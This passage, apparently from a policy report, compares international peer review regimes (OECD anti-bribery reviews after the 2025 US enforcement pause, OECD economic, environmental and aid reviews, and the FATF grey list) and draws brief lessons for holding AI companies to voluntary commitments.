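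The group was more lenient when it had only asked an agency to consider a change. It had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil bribery cases against listed companies, to consider consolidating its policies on cooperation. The SEC did so and left its guidance unchanged, and the group counted this as full implementation. The group also wanted summary data on how the agencies learned of bribery. The Justice Department supplied its figures, but the SEC refused in order to protect whistleblowers. The group accepted the Justice Department's answer for both agencies.

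None of the nine recommendations to the United States dealt with the risk that a president might tell prosecutors to stop. The reviewers concentrated on refining a system that was working. In 2008 the group had pressed Britain hard on political control of prosecutions, after a government there had shown that the danger was real.

They would not have found a warning in the president's earlier record either. Donald Trump called the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against foreign bribery, a "horrible law" in 2012, but enforcement rose during his first term. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), a law firm's annual survey, counts 164 actions by the two agencies in 2017–2020, compared with 126 in the previous four years and 96 in the following four. Many of those cases had begun under the previous administration, so the totals are weaker evidence of Trump's own preferences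 than they appear.

### The pause and the new guidelines

On 10 February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new and existing foreign bribery investigations and enforcement actions while the Attorney General reviewed them. The White House argued that strict enforcement harmed American companies by forbidding them "practices common among international competitors," as Gibson Dunn quotes it. The United States had once pressed for the Convention because of the same disadvantage.

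The Justice Department ended the pause on 9 June by issuing new guidelines. Prosecutors should now ask whether a bribe is connected to a drug cartel or other international criminal organisation, whether it took business from an identifiable American competitor, whether it threatens national security, and whether there are strong signs of corrupt intent by particular individuals. No single factor is decisive. A senior official said that corruption that does not affect American interests "should be left to our foreign counterparts."

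Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) compares the guidelines with Article 5 and notes that the department had generally not considered national economic or security interests when deciding whether to open a case. The guidelines do seem to conflict with Article 5, although a defender could reply that every prosecutor has limited staff and must choose among cases. The drafters of Article 5 were mainly worried about governments that shield their own exporters. A preference for cases in which Americans lost business does not openly shield American exporters, but it gives prosecutors less reason to pursue an American company when only its foreign rivals lost business.

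### What the other members did

The group met in March, a month after the order. According to the OECD summary of the meeting, the United States gave an oral update, other parties expressed concerns about what the order might mean for the Convention, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. Some of those concerns were about whether the order violated American obligations, according to media reports cited in Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025).

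At the same meeting, the group decided to send letters to the Norwegian and Spanish justice ministers but recorded no such letter to Washington, possibly because the American review was unfinished and members had no final policy to judge. In January 2007, however, members had publicly criticised Britain within weeks of the BAE decision, despite uncertainty. The Working Group as a whole also stated its own concerns in 2007, whereas in 2025 it said it had "heard" the concerns of other parties.

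The pause ended in the month when the United States was due to report back, but this is weak evidence that the criticism worked. The executive order had provided for a 180-day review from the start. The guidelines arrived nearly two months early and kept the emphasis on American interests. Since then the relationship seems to have weakened. Bonucci and Daniel write that the United States has visibly reduced its caseload and its engagement with the group.

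### American cases since the pause

The order required prosecutors to review cases already in court. Their decisions varied, as surveys by Gibson Dunn and Arnold & Porter show for five of the best-known prosecutions.

| Defendants | Alleged purpose of the bribes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two former executives of Cognizant | Permits for an office campus in India | Court dismissed the charges at prosecutors' request, April 2025 |
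| Carl Zaglin, head of a uniform supplier | Contracts with the Honduran police | Jury convicted, September 2025; eight years in prison |
| Charles Hobson, former coal executive | Coal contracts in Egypt | Jury convicted, February 2026 |
| Asante Berko, former banker | A power plant in Ghana | Conviction, August 2026 |
| Gautam Adani and other businessmen | Solar energy contracts in India | Prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges, May 2026 |

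The Cognizant case shows how unpredictable the review could be. The Justice Department told the court that it had reviewed the case under the order and would go to trial. A few weeks later, a newly appointed acting US attorney dropped the case under the same order.

In the Adani case, the judge found the department's first request for dismissal inadequate and demanded an explanation, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). The department replied that the alleged conduct had no effect on American companies, did not involve national security and was already under investigation in India, an explanation that closely followed the new guidelines. The judge also ordered Adani to state under oath whether anyone had promised the government something in return, because Adani's lawyers had mentioned a $10 billion investment in the United States during the talks. Adani denied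 knowing of any such promise, and prosecutors denied that the investment had played a part. A single judge thus obtained a written justification and a sworn statement, whereas the Working Group had received an oral update in March 2025.

Prosecutors have brought new cases too. Gibson Dunn counts eight foreign bribery and related actions in 2025, compared with an average of 24 over the previous four years. One was a $118.2 million settlement with a Guatemalan telecommunications company, and another was the first indictment of a company under the law in 15 years. In July 2026 an American agricultural company agreed to pay about $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The SEC brought no foreign bribery cases under the Act in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

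The United States was still enforcing its laws against foreign bribery in the autumn of 2026. Two former executives pleaded guilty in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department brought its first case under a 2023 law against foreign officials who demand bribes.

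Recent convictions, however, are a poor guide to what prosecutors are doing now, because cases can take years. One of the two executives who pleaded guilty in October had faced charges since 2013, and investigators had filed a sealed complaint against the other in 2022. The investigations that would lead to convictions in 2030 are mostly secret. Gibson Dunn's lawyers, who defend companies in such cases, know of many investigations that the department closed after the guidelines came out. Prosecutors telephoned defence lawyers to tell them of the decision, without giving detailed reasons. By the end of 2025, the department's specialised unit had shrunk to about a dozen prosecutors, less than half as many as a year earlier. Three more announced in June 2026 that they were leaving, although the department was advertising for replacements.

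### Why the outcomes differed

Britain's main problem was implementation, in the terms of the first section, and it could satisfy much of the criticism by passing a law. Parliament had to act only once, the reviewers could check the text, and later governments would have needed another vote to undo it. The United States already had the law, and its main problem is compliance. Its peers wanted prosecutors to keep using the law, which depends on many decisions over time about staff and individual cases, and a president can change the policy behind all of them in a day.

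The two governments also gave different justifications. British ministers accepted the rule but claimed there was an exceptional security threat, so other members could ask why a country that supported the Convention still had such a weak law. The US government, in its order, rejected the assumption that strict enforcement served the country's interests. Criticism from peers is less embarrassing to a government that has told its voters the old policy was a mistake. Anthropic openly revised its pause pledge, which raises a similar difficulty for anyone hoping to hold an AI company to an earlier promise.

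In 2007 the United States could also supply a penalty that the group lacked, by opening its own investigation of BAE. It is unclear who could do the same to American companies. Prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint taskforce in March 2025, six weeks after the executive order, though the head of the SFO denied that it was a reaction. Bonucci and Daniel describe it as a framework for cooperation that has not produced joint cases. British prosecutors can use the Bribery Act, whose corporate offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain. An American company could face charges in London for a bribe that American prosecutors chose to ignore.

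The credibility of peer pressure also depends on the economic power of the country under review. A warning to partners to be careful with British companies was believable in 2008, but few banks could treat every American company as suspect, and members that proposed such a warning would have to consider how Washington might respond. The United States can put far more pressure on others. In July 2026 it imposed a 25 percent tariff on Brazilian imports, and Miller & Chevalier report that one of the official grounds was that Brazil "fails to take sufficient enforcement action to combat bribery and corruption." No peer review has threatened Brazil, a member of the Working Group, with anything comparable.

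It is too early to conclude that pressure on the United States has failed. Britain passed its law 40 months after dropping the BAE case, and by the start of December 2026 fewer than 22 months had passed since the American order. Other members also continue to reform. In April 2026 Germany introduced a bill to widen corporate liability and quadruple the maximum fines, an issue the group had pursued for years. The bill may have causes other than the group's pressure, but the American retreat has evidently not led every government to relax its own efforts.

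### Designing the next round of reviews

The American case changed the debate over Phase 5. Bonucci and Daniel argue that the system had rested on an unstated assumption that one member would lead. They warn against lighter reviews for countries with a good record and want the intensity of each review to depend on current enforcement instead. Their warning fits the United States, which would have been an obvious candidate for a lighter review after its 2022 report.

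The pause also supports their case for relying less on government statistics and more on regular reports from outside government. The data the OECD released in January 2026 stopped at 2024, so they did not cover the pause. Defence lawyers knew within weeks that the Justice Department was closing investigations. They have their own interests and cannot reveal client secrets, but they could have told the group that many cases were being dropped.

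Better information would mainly expose quiet retreats. An executive order is already public, and for open retreats like that Bonucci and Daniel rely on persuasion. They want the group to present the Convention as protection for honest exporters, which they think is the most plausible way to win back governments that now think in terms of economic advantage. The argument is sound for the members as a group, but less convincing to one government that expects its companies to gain while other countries keep enforcing the ban. That government may reconsider only when the others begin to stop enforcing it too.

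Participants in the group's 2026 consultation disagreed about how much comparison the group should publish. Short country-by-country comparisons would be easy for journalists to use, but readers would treat them as league tables, which governments resist and can learn to game. Bonucci and Daniel prefer comparisons by theme, such as how long investigations take. They also propose that each country announce its enforcement goals for the coming cycle so that the next review can check them. They add that such promises are easy to make and hard to test, and should not replace the group's examination of what governments have already done.

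## OECD reviews backed by reputation alone: economic policy, environment and aid

Members of the Working Group on Bribery are bound by a treaty. In the OECD committees for economic policy, the environment and development aid, governments review one another without a binding standard or a list of offenders. A government that ignores the advice risks only its reputation. The OECD's reporting scheme for AI developers is also voluntary.

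### How much economic advice governments take

Edwards (2013), in *Can economic surveillance make a difference*, tried to measure what governments do with the advice in the OECD's economic surveys. A team of Seton Hall University students read the latest surveys of 24 countries, chosen at random from the OECD's 34 members at the time. The surveys contained 1,680 recommendations on public finances, social policy, the financial sector and market competition. Some would have been unpopular. The OECD told Austria to raise duties on alcohol, tobacco and fuel, and France to make it easier to become an architect, a notary or a hairdresser.

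Two students coded each country separately and then met to settle their disagreements. They counted a recommendation as adopted if the country had made any official change, however small, in the spirit of the recommendation. By that standard, governments adopted 52% of the advice and were still considering another 28%. Portugal adopted the most (75%) and Slovakia the least (25%).

Edwards accepts that nobody can know how much of this governments would have done anyway. The way the OECD writes the surveys probably raises the figure. The secretariat discusses its draft conclusions intensively with the reviewed government, and Lehtonen (2020) notes in *Harder governance built on soft foundations* that officials sometimes ask for tough recommendations to help them win arguments at home. A government that has helped to choose its advice should find much of it easy to accept. The students also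 relied for evidence of progress on the surveys, whose text the reviewed government has to agree to.

To get around the missing baseline, Edwards looked at countries in economic crisis, where reform should be hardest because tax rises and spending cuts hurt particular groups immediately, while the benefits come later and are spread thinly. The OECD also has no loan to offer in return. These countries still adopted 60% of its advice, compared with 51% elsewhere. Greece went from 46% before its crisis to 62% during it, and Hungary from 59% to 73%.

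But Edwards counted a country as being in crisis if it had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which usually attaches conditions to its loans to governments in financial trouble. Those conditions often include the same budget cuts and deregulation that the OECD recommends. A Greek minister who followed the OECD's advice in 2011 may have done so to secure the next loan instalment, and Edwards does not separate the two influences. Mexico adopted 66% with only a precautionary credit line, which carried no such conditions, so IMF pressure may not explain everything. But the crisis group contains only six countries. Ireland, at 51%, did no better than the average country outside the group, and Iceland, at 43%, did worse.

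Edwards suggests that the surveys might help a government that has to make painful changes, because ministers can tell voters that other countries are doing the same and can point to a policy that has already worked abroad. A crisis also discredits existing policy and sends ministers looking for a plan, much as scandals did with bribery law in Britain and Germany. These accounts explain how the OECD can help a government that already needs to act, but they give little reason to think that it can persuade a reluctant government to act.

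Edwards also compares the OECD with the IMF, which can withhold money. About 40% of the IMF programmes that Arpac, Bird and Mandilaras studied, from 1992 to 2004, broke down permanently, and the borrowers lost access to the rest of the loan. Edwards therefore finds the OECD's 52% impressive and argues that people can overstate the difference between hard and soft law. The comparison is loose, because the 52% is the share of recommendations that governments adopted at least in part, while the 40% is the share of whole programmes that collapsed, some perhaps after the borrower had met most of the conditions. It shows that a financial penalty does not guarantee compliance, but not that reputation works equally well.

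### Slow influence on environmental and energy policy

Lehtonen spent nine years as a national delegate to the committee that runs the OECD's environmental reviews, coordinated Finland's review, and joined the teams that reviewed Mexico and Russia. After later interviewing dozens of participants, Lehtonen concluded that the reviews have had little direct effect on what governments do, which is less encouraging than Edwards's conclusion.

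The reviews' influence is mostly what Lehtonen's *OECD and IEA Country Reviews and Peer Pressure* calls "conceptual". Over many years, officials come to define a problem differently or put new subjects on the agenda. Part of this happens while a country prepares for its review, when civil servants from separate ministries have to meet and agree on answers. The reviews also give environment ministries some support against the usually more powerful finance ministries.

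The environmental reviews would be a poor model for a faster-moving field. Each country is reviewed only every eight or nine years, and by then many of the policymakers have changed jobs and forgotten the last report. The OECD only encourages governments to report on their progress after five years. Reviewers mainly judge a country against its own objectives, so a government could do well by setting easy ones. Delegates from northern Europe, Canada and Australia wanted more "punchy" recommendations, but most southern European countries resisted because blunt language might give offence.

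The International Energy Agency (IEA), a sister organisation of the OECD, reviews its members' energy policies every four or five years and publishes short updates in between. The updates give members more chances to notice a lapse, but members spend only about an hour of each review meeting on real discussion.

Lehtonen thinks that any pressure comes from the fear of losing face in front of like-minded peers and works best on countries that lag behind. If the same is true of AI developers, the company with the weakest safety record would feel the most pressure, provided it had joined the group and cared what the others thought.

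Most of Lehtonen's evidence is old, and the OECD has changed the reviews somewhat since. Slow influence on how officials think is plausible but very hard to test, because officials also pick up new ideas from universities, elections and European law. Edwards and Lehtonen disagree less than it seems, because Edwards counted policy changes that matched the advice, while Lehtonen asked whether the advice had caused them.

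### A promise with a number in it

Aid is a better test because the promise is clear. Official development assistance (ODA) consists of grants and cheap loans that governments provide to promote the development and welfare of poorer countries. The idea of a target came from the World Council of Churches in the 1950s, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a report by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI). In 1969 a World Bank commission proposed that rich countries give 0.7% of their gross national income (GNI) by 1975, and the United Nations adopted the figure the next year. Britain first reached 0.7% in 2013 and then wrote the target into law. The United States never committed to the target.

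The Development Assistance Committee (DAC) reviews each donor every five or six years, with a small mid-term check in between. For Britain's check, Pilar Garrido, who heads the OECD's development directorate, and a colleague spent two days in London in late 2023 meeting the development minister, Treasury and Home Office officials, the chair of the parliamentary committee on aid, and charities. Garrido then wrote a public letter to DAC members, with a table grading progress on every recommendation. Both reviewers were OECD staff, so the other governments took part mainly by reading the results.

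### Britain's cuts

The committee approved its last full review of Britain on 9 October 2020. The first of its ten recommendations was that Britain "should continue to allocate at least 0.7% of its GNI to ODA" (OECD 2020). The next month, despite this advice from its peers, the British government announced that it would cut aid to 0.5% from 2021 as a "temporary measure" during the pandemic.

Garrido's letter, the OECD's *Mid-term Review of the United Kingdom* (2024), reported that the aid budget had shrunk by around 30%. The cuts "hit partnerships hard" because the government made them in the middle of the financial year, with "very little notice to partners". Britain was also spending much of the remaining aid at home, on hosting refugees. Donors may count some of these costs as aid, and in 2022 they made up 29% of the British total. Aid that year was officially 0.51% of national income,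 but only about 0.36% without refugee costs.

The grade for the first recommendation was "limited progress". Britain had moved sharply away from the target, but the letter's only grades were good, some and limited progress, with none for going backwards. The bribery group's grade of "not implemented" would have been accurate. Garrido found good progress on two recommendations and some progress on six, and in several of these grades he gave credit for plans in a policy paper the government had published just before the visit. Garrido wrote that the paper and other reforms "position the United Kingdom well to make further progress".

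A year later, in February 2025, the prime minister announced a further cut, to 0.3% in 2027, to pay for defence. British aid is likely to fall by about £6.5 billion, or 42%, from its 2023 peak, according to ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026). The OECD put British aid at 0.43% of national income in 2025 and wrote in its latest UK profile that this was "not in line with" the 0.7% commitment. Garrido had expected the next full review in 2027, but the OECD now gives the date as 2028, after the cut is due to be complete.

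### The American cuts

The 2022 review of the United States, with reviewers from France and Norway, recommended that it "increase its ODA both in volume and as a proportion of its GNI" (OECD (2022)). American aid was then 0.18% of national income, which the full report described as "well short" of the UN target.

According to the OECD (2022), Congress protected the aid budget during Donald Trump's first term by resisting the administration's repeated attempts to cut it. Reviewers had little opportunity to help, because the administration opted out of its mid-term review, according to Devpolicy's *US development assistance under Biden* (2022).

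In 2025 the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, the country's main aid agency. American aid fell by 56.9% in a year, the largest reduction by any donor on record, and its share of national income dropped from 0.23% to 0.09%. The OECD's 2026 profile of the United States reports this, but it still summarises the 2022 review's praise for the "overall magnitude of its foreign assistance" and lists no later review.

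### Aid from the whole group

Members of the committee gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The OECD published these figures in April and planned to publish final ones in December. After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the total was 23.1% lower than in 2024, the steepest fall on record. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the drop, but 26 of the 34 members gave less. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7% of their national income.

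The committee's chair, Carsten Staur, responded, "I can only plead that DAC donors reverse this negative trend" (OECD (2026)). In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), the OECD projected a further 6.9% drop in aid in 2026. It described the cuts as policy choices, since total aid would have grown slightly if every donor had kept giving the same share of its income.

Peer pressure is especially weak here because so many of the peers are cutting aid too. In 2025, for the first time, the five largest donors all cut their aid at once. France, which had joined in urging the United States to give more, cut its own aid by 10.9%. Norway could still urge others to give more without hypocrisy, but it is a small country. Companies that had all loosened their safety rules would be in no better position to criticise one another.

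### What the reviews changed

There is no sign that the reviews affected whether Britain or the United States cut aid, though reviewers had plainly asked both governments to maintain or increase it. Britain might have abandoned the 0.7% target sooner without the reviews, but a domestic law and support from the main parties are simpler explanations for the eight years it met the target. In the first section's condition, *p* was close to one, since anyone can look up a country's aid as a share of its income. The harm from exposure was too small compared with the billions that the governments wanted for other purposes.

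The reviews may have had a little more effect on openness. Both governments announced their cuts publicly, but they had domestic reasons to do so. British law requires ministers to explain a shortfall to Parliament, and the American administration was proud of its decision. Garrido's letter did draw attention to the share of aid that Britain was spending on refugees at home, which the headline figure concealed, and urged a cap on it. But ICAI had recommended a cap almost a year earlier, as Devex's *OECD knocks UK aid record* pointed out. Devex is a news outlet for aid professionals, who needed little persuading.

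Some of the later British cuts were also less visible than those ministers announced. The Foreign Office used to adjust its own spending so that total aid met the target, but the government ended this arrangement. As a result, the cut in 2025 was at least £1.2 billion, more than double what ministers had announced, according to Bond's *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026). Bond, a network of British aid charities, campaigns for more aid, but it worked out this figure from official documents, years before the next peer review was due.

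The clearest benefit is the quality of the record. All the donors use one definition of aid and report to one organisation, so a government cannot easily present a cut as an increase. But this is mostly due to the OECD's annual statistics, which would exist without the reviews. The record is also getting worse. The OECD has lowered its rating of British reporting to its aid database from "fair" to "improvement needed", and of American reporting from "good" to "fair".

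### Good practice as the real purpose

Defenders of the reviews can reply that compliance is the wrong measure. The OECD says the reviews are meant to improve the quality of aid by "highlighting good practices and recommending improvements". Lehtonen likewise argues that adopting recommendations is often a minor part of a review's influence, compared with the norms and habits that officials come to share.

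The record partly supports this reply. By 2020 Britain had fully implemented 44% of the recommendations from its 2014 review and partly implemented another 44%. By 2022 the United States had fully or partly implemented 15 of its 18 recommendations from 2016, even though a hostile administration was in office for most of that time. In 2023 Garrido praised Britain for cutting bureaucracy in its aid programmes and speeding up approvals. Officials can make such changes without asking a finance minister for money, and they may well learn how from other donors.

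The reply is harder to accept because the reviewers themselves put keeping Britain's 0.7% promise at the top of their list, and Britain did not keep it.

Good practice also needs money. In 2022 the OECD documented the American campaign against infectious disease as a model for other donors, including a malaria programme that covered 24 African countries. The OECD now projects that donors' aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

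## The Financial Action Task Force: non-binding standards and a public list

Britain and the United States could ignore the aid reviewers because nobody outside the review treated them differently afterwards. Governments take more notice of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The FATF cannot fine anyone. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty, though some repeat duties governments already have under United Nations rules. But it publishes a list of countries with seriously weak controls, and banks use the list when deciding which foreign customers are risky.

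The G7 governments set up the Task Force in 1989. Its members at first rejected blacklists and relied on peer review and shared expertise. They started listing countries in 2000 and have revised the process several times since. The Task Force and its nine affiliated regional bodies now evaluate nearly 200 jurisdictions.

### How the assessors reviewed Singapore

The Task Force calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. In 2024 it began a fifth round, which is meant to take six years. Singapore was one of the first countries reviewed. Assessors visited in July 2025, the members adopted the report in February 2026, and the Task Force published it in May.

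The Task Force's president appoints the assessors, and the country under review has no say in the choice. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the six assessors came from government bodies in Australia, China, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Three more people, from Finland, Israel and the World Bank, checked the draft for quality but had no power to change it. Every member must provide a minimum number of assessors. Under the procedures in FATF (2022), a member that provides too few may have to pay what the missing assessors would have cost.

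According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the other members treat a country as compliant only if it can show them that it is. This partly addresses Comley's worry that the reviewed side always knows more than the reviewers, because a government that withholds its records, or never kept any, should get a worse rating.

Assessors first compare the country's laws with the Recommendations, which takes about four months. They then spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, compared with two to four days for a bribery review. They can ask to meet banks and other private bodies without an official in the room, whereas government representatives may sit in on such meetings in a bribery review.

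The assessors rate laws and results separately. For each of the 40 Recommendations, they decide whether the country's rules are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators find and prosecute money launderers. Singapore was compliant with 24 Recommendations, largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with two. Its results were less impressive, with seven outcomes rated substantial, four moderate and none high.

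The second set of ratings matters because it revealed weaknesses in Singapore's money laundering prosecutions that a review of its statutes would have missed. Singapore got full marks for its law against money laundering and for the powers of its investigators, but only a moderate rating for how it used them. The authorities opened 11,189 investigations in five years, over 80% of them after a victim of online fraud complained. They prosecuted only 682 people. Most of the penalties fell on "money mules", who let criminals move money through their accounts, and few on the syndicates and professionals behind them.

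The assessed country can comment on two drafts and meets the assessors in person before the plenary, where the members discuss the main disputed points for three or four hours. The members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the country has no vote. A government that wants a better rating therefore has to persuade every other member, whereas in the bribery group a single friendly government could in principle hold up a report by withholding its agreement.

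The Task Force concluded that Singapore's system was competent but "must be sharper in producing demonstrable and consistent risk-based results." *FATF Praises Singapore's Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses*, a trade press article from GRC Report, presented the evaluation as a strong endorsement. Singapore's government welcomed the recommendations and said it would consider how to carry them out in proportion to its risks.

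### From ratings to the grey list

FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) gives Singapore three years to complete 12 key recommended actions, three for each of the four outcomes rated moderate. They include checking the ownership details in its company registers and prosecuting local directors and professionals who help launderers. The short list makes it harder for a government to get credit by completing easy items, as Lithuania could do with the 49 recommendations in its bribery review.

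The ratings mostly determine what happens next. A country that meets any one condition in the table's second column goes into enhanced follow-up. A country that meets any one in the third column is referred to the International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares the decisions on listing.

| Ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Referral | Singapore in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, all 40 Recommendations | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 partially compliant or non-compliant | 2 partially compliant |
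| Laws, the 6 most important Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially compliant or non-compliant | None |
| Results, moderate ratings | 6 moderate | 9 moderate or low, including at least 2 low | 4 moderate |
| Results, low ratings | 1 low | 6 low | None |

Singapore met none of these conditions, so it is in regular follow-up, the lightest form. After three years it will assess its own progress on results, and the other members will not normally analyse its report. This is a weak check on a major financial centre. In enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries grade each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If a country leaves important actions undone, the Task Force sends a mission to its ministers, then publishes a formal statement, and as a last step can consider suspending the country's membership.

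A country that the members refer to the review group usually has a year to fix its problems. If serious problems remain, the group draws up a revised plan with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. The Task Force then adds the country to its public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. A listed country reports at every second plenary, or at all three each year if it misses most of its deadlines.

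A country whose government still makes too little progress can be put on the list commonly called the blacklist. The Task Force then asks its members to make their banks apply extra checks to business with that country. In the worst cases, it also asks members to take countermeasures, such as restricting transactions. In January 2026 the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide from a company that trains compliance staff. The guide lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list.

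Before a country can leave the grey list, at least five members of the review group make another visit to check that the reforms are in place, that officials are keeping them up and that ministers still support them. Senegal came off the list in October 2024 after a successful visit, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23 25 October 2024* (2024). At the same plenary the Task Force added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon.

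The procedures also cover backsliding. Any delegation can nominate a country for review if it has "substantially backtracked" since its evaluation, and a nominated country does not get the usual one-year grace period. Members can also order a new assessment if a country repeals an important law or a court makes it unenforceable. The OECD's aid reviewers, by contrast, had no grade for a government that was backsliding. But a delegation has to make the nomination, and governments may hesitate to nominate a powerful ally.

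### Banks supply the penalty

Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, and the Task Force does not ask banks to apply extra checks to a country merely because it is on the grey list. Many banks apply them anyway, because their own regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. They therefore rate each foreign customer's risk partly by its country. The European Union also keeps a list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the Task Force's lists, and the law requires European banks to apply extra checks to business with those countries. The penalty for being grey-listed therefore depends partly on binding rules, even though the Task Force's standards are voluntary.

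According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, a bank may demand more documents from a client in a country with a poor evaluation, or refuse its business. This matters most to local banks, which need accounts with large foreign banks to make payments in dollars or euros. They have a reason to lobby their government for reform, or at least for whatever will get the country off the list.

In the bribery reviews, pressure often reached only a delegate who could not persuade the finance ministry. A finance minister is much more likely to listen to the country's largest banks. Banks abroad act to protect themselves from fines and losses, so they don't have to care about the Task Force's aims or agree to punish anyone. In the first section's condition, outsiders impose C, the cost of exposure, and the reviewers only need to give those outsiders information they trust. Insurers, investors or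 large customers might impose a similar cost on AI companies.

### Evidence that listing costs money

Julia Morse, a political scientist, has made the best-known case for this mechanism. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that banks moved resources away from countries after the Task Force listed them, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. The evidence for the first finding is a statistical association between listing and lower cross-border banking liabilities, a measure of the business that banks do across borders. Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, argues that domestic banks then campaign for new rules, which, according to UCLA's summary, leads to "deep and significant compliance improvements."

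In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, all fell. Countries with weak controls often have other problems that drive investors away, which makes the effect of grey-listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of many other influences to control for, but they could not control for influences missing from their data.

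Payments data suggest a smaller effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. In a later version of the research, they repeated the test that had linked listing to cross-border banking, using a more complete record of listings and newer methods for comparing countries listed at different times. The link was no longer statistically significant, and they found no significant effect of listing on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

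Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this by how banks make decisions. A bank may have to screen its clients against dozens or hundreds of official lists, some of which conflict. It can also buy detailed, up-to-date information on each client from specialist firms, so a warning about a whole country adds little. They call the supposed financial penalty a "rational myth", meaning that governments change their laws because they and everyone around them believe that listing will hurt.

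Listing may still do harm that these results do not capture. Banks may react to a bad evaluation published a year or more before the listing, which a before-and-after comparison could miss. Annual national totals can also hide the loss of a few accounts that matter greatly to a small country. But the 7.6% estimate looks fragile because other researchers found no significant effect on similar flows. It seems likely that listing does some financial damage in some countries, and that governments often expect more damage than they suffer.

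Because C is an expected cost, the threat of listing may change a government's behaviour even if the actual damage would be small. A deterrent that depends on expectation is less secure, though, because each country that goes through a listing without much harm gives the next one a reason to worry less.

### South Africa on and off the list

Under the threat of listing, South Africa changed its laws quickly, but other changes took longer. Its evaluation, published in October 2021, found serious weaknesses in 20 of the 40 Recommendations and in all 11 outcomes. The country then had a year to improve. In December 2022 Parliament passed two acts, one of which amended five statutes and covered, among other things, who really owns companies and trusts.

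The new laws fixed most of the legal problems, but the Task Force put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 because the country still had too few practical results. Many of the 22 items in its action plan required evidence of sustained work, such as more requests to other countries for help and more seizures of criminal assets. By February 2025 South Africa had dealt with all but two items, which concerned the investigation and prosecution of complex money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors visited in July, and the Task Force removed the country from the list in October 2025, 32 months after adding it.

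The threat of listing best explains why Parliament passed the two acts only weeks before the Task Force's decision. South Africa also had its own reasons for reform. A judicial inquiry had recently documented how politicians and their business associates looted state companies, and prosecutors were struggling to bring the cases to court. The listing could not supply experienced investigators, which would explain why the prosecutions took longest. But it kept the government reporting on the prosecutions long after the laws were passed.

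Unlike Britain after the BAE affair, South Africa had to show prosecutions as well as a new law, and a team checked its progress before it left the list. Nobody can yet tell how well the improvements will last. The next full evaluation will test this, as will any earlier nomination for backsliding.

### Laws for show

Critics argue that much of this compliance is superficial. They say that governments adopt the rules and banks fill in the forms, but launderers still find ways around the rules. Case-Ruchala and Nance similarly describe compliance as largely ceremonial.

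In an experiment published in 2014, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed company-formation firms in more than 180 countries to see whether they would ask for proof of identity, as the Task Force's standards require. About half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, complied less often than those in tax havens.

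The Task Force responds that it now concentrates on results. It writes in its account of the evaluations that "having the laws in the books is not enough." The emails were sent before it introduced separate ratings for effectiveness in 2013, so they cannot show whether the new approach has worked. South Africa was listed after it had passed its new laws, which is some evidence that it has. However, a government can improve its statistics by opening many small cases. Singapore's assessors noticed that it had done something similar, though its aim seems to have been to help fraud victims rather than to impress the assessors.

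### Harm to poor countries

Listing may hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. Exporters may wait longer for payment, and migrants may pay more to send money home. Poor countries also have fewer officials to write the laws and collect the evidence that the assessors want.

In October 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria in response. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries and other countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion, twice the previous threshold, for active review. It will normally leave out countries the United Nations classes as least developed, unless they pose a significant risk (FATF, 2024). Any of these countries it reviews can get two years to improve instead of one. The Task Force expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

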